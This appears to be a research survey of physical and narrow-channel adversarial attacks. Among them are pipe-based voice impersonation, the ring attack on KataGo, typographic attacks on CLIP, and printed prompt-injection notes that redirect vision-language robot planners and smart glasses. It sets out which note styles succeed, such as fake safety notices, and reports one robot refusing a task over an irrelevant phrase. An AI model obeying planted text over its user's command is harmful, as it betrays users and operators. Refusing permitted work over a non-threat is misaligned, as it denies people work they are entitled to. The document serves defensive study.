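| Three versions of Void, which analyses the frequencies in speech | 92–98% | 87–92% | 93–96% |

Before retraining, even the best detector missed about three quarters of the attacks. The detectors were right that a live person was speaking, but a liveness check can show that a sound came from a person without showing that it is the person's natural voice.

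Retraining greatly improved the best detector. Ahmed and colleagues warn that retrained detectors perform much worse on unfamiliar pipes. The share of missed attacks doubled for the loudspeaker detector, but rose only from 19% to 22% for the best detector. A more serious concern is that an attacker who knew about the retraining could switch from pipes to an object that changes the voice differently. The researchers did not test this.

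### Attacking with legal moves only

Go is a good test of a narrow channel because its rules define every acceptable input. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A move carries at most 8.5 bits of information, there is no sensor to deceive, and the program rejects illegal moves. Go programs also play far better than people, so they should have few weaknesses left.

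In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program against fixed copies of KataGo that it could query freely. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and detected the danger too late.

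Having KataGo search more positions per move reduced the attacker's win rate but didn't stop the attack. The 97.3% win rate was against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. With 10 million positions, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, and at that setting KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and could win even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, but once that was done, a person could learn the method from the attacker's games.

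A filter that checked each move separately would have found nothing wrong, because the attack was in the sequence of moves. An attack on a kiosk that remembers earlier orders could work the same way.

### Three defences for Go programs

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into ending the game while behind on points. They then barred KataGo from ending a game until doing so could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against this protected version, it found the ring attack.

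The ring attack has proved harder to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to include examples of the attack in KataGo's training. The second was to put a version of KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against a newly improved attacker. The third was to build a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

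All three defences failed against attackers trained to beat them. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the number of positions the defending program searched per move.

| Defence | Positions searched | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
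| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences still made attacks harder. The defended programs nearly always beat the attackers they had trained against, and new attackers won less often than the original had. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, the win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The program trained over nine rounds lost 81% of games to another new attacker when it searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

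Copying the attacks by hand became harder too. Pelrine repeatedly failed with one attack once KataGo searched 256 positions or more. Another took over 20 attempts, but a third took only three. The program with the different network was the easiest to beat. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a known attack takes few resources, but that their defences don't work well against new versions of it, even versions that look much the same to a person.

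Board size also mattered. The characteristic attacks appeared only on boards of at least 11 by 11, although the researchers trained mainly for the full 19 by 19 board and may have missed attacks on smaller ones. KataGo's developer believes the program already plays close to perfectly on an 8 by 8 board. Keeping each move simple is not enough to protect a Go program, but it may become safe when the whole game is small enough to master.

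### Who found the attack?

In the experiments with drawings, light, pipes and Go, a computer did most of the work of finding the attack. The table shows what the computer did and what the person did.

| Study | What the computer found | What people did | Success with the computer's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khachaturov and colleagues | Positions for the lines | Copied them with a marker | 46% or 78% of copies |
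| Nara and Matsui | Shapes of the curves | Copied them on a screen | 66% to 84% of copies |
| Cao and colleagues | Colours for the light | Lit and photographed a print | 88% in the best conditions |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Whom each speaker could impersonate with which pipe | Spoke through the pipe | 61.61% of predicted impersonations |
| Wang and colleagues | A losing pattern in KataGo's play | Learned it and played it | Over 90% of games against one bot |

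These results count against any defence that relies on people being too imprecise to deliver an attack. An attacker can choose inputs that work despite mistakes, and the person who delivers them needs no technical knowledge.

Most of these searches needed a copy of the model or thousands of answers from it. A defender would therefore obstruct them more by hiding the model's scores and limiting the number of queries than by banning equipment at the kiosk, unless an attack found on a similar model also worked on this one.

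### What people manage on their own

There is much less evidence about attackers who have no computed guidance. Neither drawing study tested random scribbles. These might also have fooled the classifier fairly often in one of the studies, since printing and scanning alone changed a third of its answers. The tests of random colours, which got past the commercial face checks 10.6% and 3.2% of the time, are closer to a test of unguided attack, but the researchers did not report how often prints in ordinary light would have passed.

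*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) has a more useful design. An attacker limited to legal moves tries to make a generative model reply with an illegal one. One attacker chooses moves using the model's own probabilities and another chooses at random, so comparing them can show how much using the probabilities helps.

The history of KataGo, a Go program, suggests that people can overlook a serious weakness for years. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its flaws before their own program found them. Probably few of those players were looking for such a strange way to win, so this doesn't prove that people couldn't have found it.

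People find some weaknesses through ordinary play. Ryan Li, a professional, beat the program with the different network after choosing a notoriously difficult opening, which early versions of KataGo had also misplayed. Once the ring attack was public, online players found new arrangements of it, which KataGo's developer added to KataGo's training. People may need a computer to discover such an attack, but they can find some variations of it without one.

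The success rate for unaided voice imitation, 6.2% overall, also varied widely between people. Seven of the twelve volunteers never succeeded, while two others achieved 11 of the 14 successes and fooled the model in about a quarter of their attempts. People with a talent for imitation are more likely to attempt a real attack, and they can practise for longer than 20 minutes.

Repeated attempts raise the risk further. The volunteers had five tries at each of 45 targets and succeeded at least once with eight targets, or 18%. If every try had carried the same independent 6.2% chance, the figure would have been about 27%, but the successes clustered on a few people and targets. A voice check that allows five tries would still be weak protection for a customer whose voice a talented imitator can match.

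Language probably gives unaided attackers their best chance, because everyone has experience of persuading, pretending and asking for unreasonable things. The man who ordered 18,000 cups of water, for example, didn't need a computer to come up with that request. Few people can guess which lines will make a classifier fail, or which pipe to speak through so that a speaker-recognition system identifies them as someone else.

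## Do handwriting and printed signs limit attacks through a camera?

If the restaurant does add a camera to its kiosk for paper vouchers, an attacker can hold up a piece of paper with ordinary words written on it. Faint changes to a picture may be lost when the camera captures it, but vision-language models can read, so a written note only has to be legible.

### How a label changes what a model sees

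CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches pictures with descriptions, and many vision-language models use it as their image encoder. It converts a picture into a list of numbers, v, and each possible description into another list, t. It then picks the description with the highest cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (v · t) / (|v| |t|)

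Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) record in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that the project's researchers noticed CLIP was learning to read. A written word in a picture made CLIP more likely to identify the picture as the thing the word names. The Decoder described an apple that CLIP mistook for a music player because of a handwritten label. In another picture, a few currency symbols made CLIP classify a poodle as a piggy bank. OpenAI noted that such an attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

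Words also give an attacker more control than shapes do, because the attacker can write the wrong answer they want the classifier to give. Hand-drawn marker lines often made a classifier give a wrong answer, but rarely the one the attacker wanted.

### Handwritten notes on real objects

The first examples were a handful of pictures. *SCAM* (2025), by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, contains 1,162 photographs. Nine people using nine smartphones photographed everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word or short phrase in their own handwriting. The set covers 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. Choosing one of the 206 words or phrases takes less than 8 bits, compared with about 60 bits for four marker lines.

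The researchers made two edited copies of every photograph. In one they covered the writing with the note's colour, and in the other they replaced it with the same word in a computer font. They then had 99 CLIP-type models and 12 vision-language models choose between the object and the word on the note. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten | Computer font |
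|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one of OpenAI's larger versions | 99% | 34% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 52% | 65% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 99% | 58% | 55% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99% | 85% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 85% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99% | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |

Guessing between two options would score 50%, so this version of CLIP did worse than chance. The format may make the models look somewhat weaker than they are in use, because it didn't allow the answer "a clock with a note beside it."

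Handwriting protected the CLIP-type models a little. Their accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwritten notes and 36 with the computer font. Handwriting didn't protect the vision-language models, which chose the word on the note in about 28% of the photographs with handwritten notes and 26% of the computer-made ones.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that computer-made notes are a good substitute for real ones in research, though this holds better for average success rates than for single photographs. When a handwritten note fooled a CLIP-type model, the computer-made copy also did so about 95% of the time, compared with 62% for the vision-language models. A developer who tests a system with computer-made notes can therefore estimate how often real notes will fool it, but may miss many of the specific notes that do.

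Larger notes caused more mistakes. Vision-language models with larger language models usually resisted the notes better, although Llama 3.2 90B did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA. Ten versions of one CLIP-type design that differed only in their training data scored between 68% and 92% on the handwritten notes.

### From a wrong name to a wrong action

A written label can make a model misname an object, and a note containing an instruction is a prompt injection delivered through the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to attack systems for landing drones, driving cars and tracking objects from the air, as well as a real robotic vehicle. They report that their signs worked better than earlier attacks.

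*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of note on one simple task. A camera looked down on a table with plastic fruit and vegetables and three baskets: blue for fruit, green for vegetables and red for everything else. A vision-language model received a photograph and a command to place some fruit, and replied with a plan naming an item and a basket. The robot arm didn't carry out the plans.

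The researchers printed 20 attack notes, five of each of four types, and one harmless greeting as a control. They photographed each note in three arrangements of the table and combined every photograph with three versions of the command. They ran each combination ten times on each of three models, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the plan matched what the note called for. The table gives the success rates, averaged over the three commands.

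| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general label for a place or basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A different sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| A message posing as an official or safety notice | 72% | 70% | 11% |
| A direct contradiction of the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

The greeting never changed a plan in the attacker's favour, so the wording of the notes caused the failures, not their mere presence. The 1,800 attack trials on each model cover only 180 different situations, and the repeats add little evidence because the researchers set the models to give nearly the same answer each time.

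Attacks on two of the models succeeded more often when the command was more detailed. When the command said only where to put the fruit, attacks succeeded 19% of the time on GPT-4o and 21% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When it spelled out the whole sorting rule, the rates were 32% and 41%. Notes with a different sorting rule worked only against the detailed command. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives a note something to overwrite.

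### Noticing a note and obeying it

A model can resist a note because it pays no attention to it, or because it reads the note and sticks to the command. Samarakoon and colleagues asked each model to explain its plan briefly, and searched the explanations for references to the note. Nearly every successful attack (99.9%) came with such a reference. The success rate is therefore close to a product of two shares:

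success rate ≈ share of trials that mention the note × share of those in which the model obeys it

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Attacks succeeded at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned notes less often than Gemini but obeyed three quarters of those it mentioned. If a later version noticed every note and obeyed the same share, attacks would succeed almost three times as often. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned notes least often. It also rejected most of those it mentioned, which is a sounder basis for safety than not noticing them.

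However, the split is based on explanations the models wrote after choosing the item and the basket. A model may have read a note without mentioning it, so models probably notice notes more often than the first column shows.

### Notes seen through smart glasses

In the sorting task, the camera always viewed the note from the same place, but a person wearing smart glasses sees signs from many distances and angles. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed printed notes in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. They gave the photographs to 12 vision-language models, along with questions a wearer might ask. Some notes were meant to change a decision by making the model refuse to help, give the wrong direction to an exit or describe stairs as flat ground. Others were meant to make it use offensive language or describe a person or an event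 unfairly.

Li and colleagues summarise their results as success rates of up to 96% in simulated settings and 60% in real ones. The 60% seems to be an average over tasks, since the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 61% when the camera faced the note. The notes did better on some individual tasks, succeeding every time on Qwen3-VL-235B in all three decision tasks. On the question about stairs, they succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62% on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these rates are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 photographs.

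The next table shows how success changed with distance, light and angle. The side view was at 45 degrees.

| Model | 1 m | 2 m | 2.5 m | Bright | Dim | Front | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 50% | 29% | 55% | 48% | 61% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 43% | 29% | 48% | 39% | 44% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41% | 31% | 30% | 36% | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 0% | 18% | 13% | 15% | 11% |
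| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 5% | 9% | 7% |

Distance made the most difference, while dim light and an angled view had only a small effect. At 2.5 metres, the notes no longer worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but they still worked on both Gemini models almost a third of the time.

Larger models were generally more vulnerable in these tests, whereas in Westerhoff and colleagues' tests they were generally safer. The tasks may explain the difference. A stronger language model can work out that a word on a sticky note doesn't turn a clock into a taxi, but it may also be better at reading an instruction and carrying it out. A model's family doesn't reliably predict its vulnerability either. Qwen3-VL-32B was the safest of three models in a fruit-sorting test, but its larger relative was the most vulnerable of 12 in a smart-glasses test. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan,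 Mendapara and Garg (2026) also found large differences between models and concluded that no single defence will suit them all.

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. Chen and Ghadiyaram's tests with on-screen writing showed that text in pictures can still mislead newer models, including Gemini 3.7 Flash.

### Do physical conditions stop attacks or only untidy ones?

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed notes in the path of a small vehicle with a camera, steered by six models from 2024 or earlier. They also had ten volunteers rate the legibility of the writing in the camera's pictures from 1 (unrecognisable) to 5 (very clear). The table averages the success rates across the six models.

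| Condition | Average success | Legibility to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 93% | 5 |
| 3 metres | 77% | 4 |
| 4 metres | 60% | 3 |
| 5 metres | 23% | 2 |
| Daytime | 91% | 5 |
| Night | 86% | 3 |
| Facing the camera | 92% | 5 |
| 45 degrees to the side | 71% | 4 |
| 60 degrees to the side | 15% | 3 |
| Smooth floor, clear picture | 92% | 5 |
| Rough ground, blurred picture | 41% | 2 |

These rates are much higher than those from the smart glasses, partly because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the reply contained the word the note was meant to elicit. This would include replies that repeated the word while rejecting the note. The researchers also used a computer to choose among 100 candidate notes, favouring those a model could transcribe most accurately.

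Attacks generally succeeded less often as the writing became harder for people to read. An attacker can make the writing easier to read by making it larger or choosing a better spot. This may not even be necessary if the camera is on a vehicle, because a note that is too far away to read gets larger in the picture as the vehicle approaches.

Legibility doesn't fully explain the success rates, though, because steep viewing angles and tilted writing reduced success more than they reduced legibility to people. The volunteers rated notes 3 for legibility at four metres, at night and at 60 degrees, but the success rates were 60%, 86% and 15% respectively. Ling and colleagues describe the attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint, which their figures support up to about 45 degrees but not at 60. In simulations, they also tilted the writing itself by 45 degrees. People still found it perfectly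 clear, but average success in a simulated city fell from 90% to 47%.

Under good conditions, an attack that uses readable text may be almost as effective in the real world as in a picture file. On navigation tasks, Ling and colleagues' notes succeeded on GPT-4o between 90% and 98% of the time in simulation and 95% of the time on the real vehicle. On Llama 3.2 90B, they did slightly better on the real vehicle than in simulation. Li and colleagues' drop from 96% to 60% suggests a larger loss, but each figure is the highest from a different set of pictures.

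Conditions at a kiosk suit the attacker because the customer stands close to the camera, in good light, and holds the voucher still so that the system can read it. Anything the restaurant does to make genuine vouchers easier to read will also make a hostile note easier to read.

### Models that are safe because they cannot read

Bad handwriting is a weak obstacle for current models. In *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), general-purpose vision-language models recognised handwritten exam answers with about 98% accuracy, and handled joined-up writing, crossed-out answers and answers outside the box.

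Some models have also been harder to attack in languages other than English. Ling and colleagues found that notes in English succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 98% of the time, but notes in Chinese, French or Spanish succeeded only 19% to 24% of the time. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, with success rates of 95% for English and 87% or 88% for the others.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, investigated why such gaps arise. They wrote harmful requests into pictures in 12 languages and gave them to three families of open models. Two of these, PALO and PARROT, had learned most of their languages late in training. Both reliably read and followed English writing but could seldom read other scripts, so they gave fewer harmful answers in those languages without refusing more often. Malik and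 colleagues call this "safety-by-failure". Qwen3-VL, which had learned from many languages throughout its training, recognised the requests and refused a substantial share of them in every language.

Steep angles and tilted writing may protect a robot in the same way. As with misleading speech, this protection would last only until the developer improves the model's recognition, which developers have good reason to do because a robot that misses tilted labels is less useful.

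People's limits as readers can also help an attacker, because the wearer may miss a note that the glasses pick up. Li and colleagues tested notes in a language the wearer might not know and notes in ink that people can hardly see in ordinary light. They report that the models could still read both, but they give no separate success rates.

### Hiding the writing from the model

These attacks depend on legible text, so the most direct defence is to remove it. Samarakoon and colleagues tested this on the fruit-sorting task with masking, in which a program finds text in the picture and paints over it before the model receives the picture. They also tested two other defences. One was an instruction to ignore any writing in the scene. In the other, the same model looked again at the picture, the command and the plan, and corrected the plan if necessary. The table gives the attack success rates.

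| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore writing | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Separate check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking stopped every attack in 5,400 trials. The instruction worked well on Gemini but less well on GPT-4o, which still followed two of the notes every time when the command included the sorting rule. None of the defences made the models worse at placing fruit when the note was harmless. But sorting fruit doesn't require reading, so the test couldn't show the main drawback of masking, which is that it also hides labels a robot needs to fetch medicine or find a warehouse shelf.

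Li and colleagues tried to keep useful text by masking only what looks hostile. Their program finds each piece of writing, uses a language model to score how likely it is to be a hostile instruction, and blurs it if the score is high. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate in the three decision tasks fell from 100% to between 12% and 15%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rate for the question about stairs fell from 62% to 23%. They say the effect on ordinary use is limited but give no measurements.

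Ling and colleagues also compared strict masking, which covers all text, with a looser version that covers only text containing suspicious keywords. Strict masking protected best. The looser version let more attacks through because a note can give an instruction without using any of them. None of these researchers tested notes designed to get past masking, such as notes in writing that the masking program misses but the model can read.

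Another approach changes the model's image encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes a way to find which parts of a CLIP encoder respond to written words rather than to objects. Adjusting those parts, without retraining, made models better at recognising objects and answering questions about pictures that contained misleading text. This suits the apple with the wrong label, but it is less clearly a remedy for written instructions, because a robot that has to understand signs must read them.

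### The wet-paint warning

Some writing is meant to change what a robot does. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o to put a toy rabbit in a box. Beside the toy was a handwritten warning that its paint was still wet. The robot should have heeded the warning, but it planned to move the toy anyway. In a second scene, a nearby artwork contained a phrase unrelated to the task. Instead of ignoring the phrase, as it should have, the robot raised a safety alert and refused to continue.

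So it made both possible mistakes, and a simple filter can prevent only one of them. The researchers showed this in a larger test with an image-editing system based on GPT-4o. Some pictures contained misleading instructions, and others contained legitimate ones, such as a copyright notice forbidding changes. The researchers counted the system as following the text if its plan was closer to what the text called for than to the user's request.

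| Defence | Misleading text followed | Legitimate text followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 56% |
| Filter that removes all instructions from pictures | 0% | 0% |
| Separate steps for observing and judging | 1% | 99% |

The filter makes the system ignore every copyright notice, and on a robot it would also hide warnings such as wet-paint signs. Tests that measure only attacks miss these failures, so the filter looks perfect in them.

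The third defence, which Chang and colleagues designed, calls the model three times. The first call lists all the writing and symbols in the picture without acting on them. The second compares the list with the user's request and a set of rules for the situation, and classifies the text as a legitimate constraint or a distraction. The third makes a plan that follows or disregards the text. With this defence, the robot left the wet toy alone and ignored the artwork. A simulated drone also disregarded a sign marking a rooftop as a safe landing place, because the picture showed people standing there.

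The defence worked with most of the seven models the researchers tested, but DeepSeek-VL-7B still followed only 38% of the legitimate text. Three calls also take longer than one, which matters in a moving car, and the second call has to read text that an attacker may have written. Notes that falsely reported the task as finished reduced the share of legitimate text the system followed from 99% to 81%. Chang and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to deceive both the observing and the judging step, but they didn't test notes written to do so.

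A more basic difficulty is that a picture doesn't show who wrote a sign. The drone could reject a false sign because the people on the roof contradicted it. But nothing in a photograph contradicts a forged wet-paint warning beside a dry toy, and a careful person would obey it too. The harm is small if a forged sign can only stop the robot from moving a toy, but much greater if it can make the robot do something new. The kiosk's camera is there only to read vouchers, so its designer can avoid most of the problem by having a separate program read the voucher's number and pass only that to the language model.

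## Are gesture, touch and other sensor interfaces safer because they carry few commands?

Interfaces based on gestures, touches or brain signals often use a program called a recogniser to turn the sensor's signal into one command from a short list. The rest of the system receives only that command.

A short list of commands limits what an attacker can ask for. But it doesn't stop an attacker from making the recogniser mistake one command for another, because recognition depends on the raw signal.

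### A few commands from thousands of measurements

Suppose the kiosk accepts ten hand gestures, each of which selects a meal, so one gesture carries about 3.3 bits. If no gesture can issue a refund, nobody can get a refund by fooling the recogniser, and the worst result is the wrong meal.

The recogniser needs far more than 3.3 bits to tell the gestures apart. The table shows how much data three real interfaces use to choose one command. The armband, which senses muscle activity, is from *Radio Adversarial Attacks on EMG-based Gesture Recognition Networks* (Xie, 2025). The two spellers, which let people type using brain signals, are from *Tiny noise, big mistakes* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

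| Interface | Possible commands | Bits per command | Measurements used to choose one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle-sensing armband | 7 gestures | 2.8 | 416 |
| Speller with flashing rows and columns | 36 characters | 5.2 | about 480,000 |
| Speller with flickering characters | 40 characters | 5.3 | about 2,800 |

At its most reliable setting, the speller with flashing rows and columns takes 31.5 seconds to enter a character. That is about a sixth of a bit per second, or a sixtieth of the rate of typing. Yet its 64 electrodes deliver 15,360 measurements a second.

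Small changes to many sensor measurements can add up, as they can with the pixels of a picture. If Fort's hypothesis is right, an interface that takes in many measurements but recognizes few commands should be especially easy to attack.

A recogniser may respond to parts of the signal that contain no command. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of radio-wave sensing, describes an attack that misled a radar gesture recogniser by changing only the padding frames and leaving the frames that showed the gesture untouched.

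### Interfering with gestures by radio

The armband in Xie's experiment has eight electrodes that pick up the electrical activity of the forearm muscles. Its wiring also unintentionally picks up radio signals. Xie used white-box access to the gesture recogniser to calculate an interfering signal, then transmitted it by radio from a metre away while a person made gestures. The table compares this attack with cruder interference at the same power.

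| Interference | Gestures recognised correctly | Attacker's chosen gesture recognised instead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | – |
| Random noise | 75.2% | 1.1% |
| Fixed signal from an earlier attack | 71.2% | 5.4% |
| Signal calculated for this recogniser | 58.3% | 25.2% |

Random noise could also have caused more than half of the lost accuracy. Knowing the recogniser mattered more for choosing which wrong gesture it reported than for lowering its accuracy. If the calculated signal had spread its errors evenly over the six wrong gestures, it would have produced the chosen one only about 7% of the time.

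Distance gave some protection. With the transmitter at the same power, the recogniser identified 86% of gestures correctly at three metres and 94% at five metres. A stronger transmitter reduced accuracy further and extended the range.

The exact figures call for some caution because the paper gives the same accuracy for two different transmitter powers, and in one place confuses the accuracy with the size of the drop. The experiment took place in one unobstructed room, with an attacker who knew everything about the recogniser. Xie reported the weakness to manufacturers and suggests shielding, but did not test it. Shielding would have to let the armband's own Bluetooth signal through.

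Other gesture systems detect how a moving hand disturbs the Wi-Fi signals in a room, so there is no device on the arm to interfere with. According to *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024), an attack called WiAdv imitated these disturbances by radio and fooled one such system more than 70% of the time, without access to its internals.

### Changing what a brain-computer speller writes

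Some people with severe paralysis can communicate only through a brain-computer speller. The user wears electrodes on the scalp and looks at a character on a screen. In one design, the rows and columns of a grid flash in turn, and the brain responds when the chosen character lights up. In another, every character flickers at its own rate, and the brain signal follows the rate of the character the user is looking at.

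Zhang and colleagues calculated a small disturbance for each character and added it to recorded brain signals. In tests on the flashing speller with recordings from two people, they made the recogniser output a character of their choice more than 90% of the time on average. They also report success on recordings from eight patients with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people.

For the flickering speller, the researchers selected the eight people out of 35 for whom it normally worked best. The attack succeeded 70% to 100% of the time for six of them, while the other two showed some resistance.

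The disturbance had less than a hundredth of the power of the brain signal. Random noise of similar power had almost no effect on either speller, so a developer who tested only with random noise would have concluded that both were robust.

These attacks were digital, and the attacker needed example recordings to calculate the disturbance. On the flashing speller, the attacker also had to know exactly when each row and column lit up, and success fell quickly if the timing was off. Hiding the timing might therefore help, although Zhang and colleagues think attackers could find a way around this. Attacks on the flickering speller still worked with less exact timing.

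Later papers discuss these obstacles. Xie describes an earlier attack, Brain-Hack, that used radio to inject false brain signals into the electrodes' circuitry, so an attacker may not need to edit the data. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) covers attacks that researchers prepare on public models of brain signals and then transfer to private models without querying the private ones.

A user who sees the wrong letters appear will probably stop using the speller, which limits the damage if they can also talk or type. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a patient has no other way to communicate, an attacker could change what the patient says, or doctors might take the patient's silence to mean that communication is impossible. The command list contains at most 40 characters, but users can combine them to spell any message.

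### Why sensors accept signals they were not built for

The armband's makers built it to measure muscles, but it also accepted radio waves. Many sensors have similar weaknesses. In their 2020 paper *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yan, Shin and colleagues proposed a common way to describe them.

They treat a sensor as a chain of components. In a microphone, a thin membrane turns sound into an electrical signal, an amplifier strengthens it, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and a converter turns the result into numbers. If xᵢ is the signal that enters component i, and nᵢ is the noise there, the next component receives

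xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

For the whole chain, the measurement is y = f(x₁, n), where x₁ is the physical signal and n lists the noise at every component. An attacker adds deliberate interference, a′, at one or more points:

y = f(x₁, n + a′)

Engineers design sensors to handle noise, which is accidental and usually weak, but an attacker can choose a signal that produces a particular measurement. Yan and colleagues call the sensor a "chain of blind trust" because each component treats whatever it receives as valid.

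The set of accepted inputs, A, contains anything that changes the numbers at the end of the chain, including signals that enter partway along it. The kiosk designer may wrongly think that A contains only audible sounds, because the microphone's specification lists only those.

A defender can stop an attack by breaking any step it depends on. Yan and colleagues find that five or fewer steps are enough to describe many attacks, and that different sensors share the same weak steps. Their analysis leaves out attacks that change the thing being measured. If someone points a hairdryer at a thermometer, the thermometer correctly measures the temperature of the hot air, and so would a better sensor.

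A newer paper with the same short title, *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), separates two kinds of unintended input. One is the right type of signal but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound entering a microphone. The other is a different type of signal, such as light. Xiao and colleagues point out that manufacturers can miss both because they mostly test how accurately a sensor measures its intended signal. The researchers conclude that better sensor design can't completely remove these weaknesses, which come from the physical properties of materials and circuits.

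### Voice commands that nobody hears

In 2017, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, showed that ultrasound could carry commands to voice assistants. A microphone's filter should remove sounds too high for people to hear, but the signal reaches other components first. These distort it slightly, which adds a small amount of the signal's square to the output:

output = Ax + Bx²

When x contains two tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂, the squared term also produces a tone at f₁ − f₂, which can be audible even though both original tones are above the audible range. This new tone is already present when the signal reaches the filter, so the filter lets it through like ordinary sound.

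The researchers tested 16 devices with seven speech recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. Every device responded, though one iPhone accepted only the phrase that wakes the assistant. The maximum working distance was between 2 and 175 centimetres, depending on the device. Siri also checks whether the wake phrase is in the phone owner's voice, but 35 of 89 synthetic voices passed this check on an iPhone that the researchers had trained with a different synthetic voice.

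Light can travel much further. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that microphones respond to a laser whose brightness varies like a sound wave. All 17 devices they tested accepted commands this way at close range. The table compares the greatest distances the two studies reported for some similar products.

| Device | Ultrasound | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon smart speaker | 1.65 m | at least 110 m |
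| iPad | 0.92 m | 20 m |
| Samsung Galaxy phone | 0.36 m | 5 m |
| iPhone | 0.18 m | 10 m |

The devices were different models, and the light test was stricter because a device had to recognise every command three times in a row. The smart speaker was tested only up to 110 metres because that was the length of the corridor. The attacker needs careful aim and a clear view of the microphone, but a closed window doesn't block the light. The attack works from another building, although people often assume that anyone who can talk to a speaker in their home has a right to be there.

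A customer at the kiosk gains little from either attack, because they can already say any order aloud. The attacks are more useful to a third party who wants to add something to another customer's order without anyone hearing, or to an attacker who can't get close enough to speak.

The commands a system accepts still limit what an attacker can do by injecting them. Sugawara and colleagues used light to unlock front doors and start cars, but only where the owner had connected the lock or car to the voice assistant. If a speaker could only play music, an attacker could have done little more than play unwanted songs.

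The list of possible requests has grown much longer as assistants have begun to use language models. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) extends inaudible attacks from short commands to jailbreaks of speech-driven language models. It also notes that one earlier method needed only ordinary loudspeakers.

### Fixing a microphone

Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, several other companies and a major microphone supplier about the problem before publishing. The researchers also noticed that some microphone makers already cover the chip inside with opaque resin. When they did this to a test microphone, shining the laser on the chip no longer worked, but shining it on the membrane still did.

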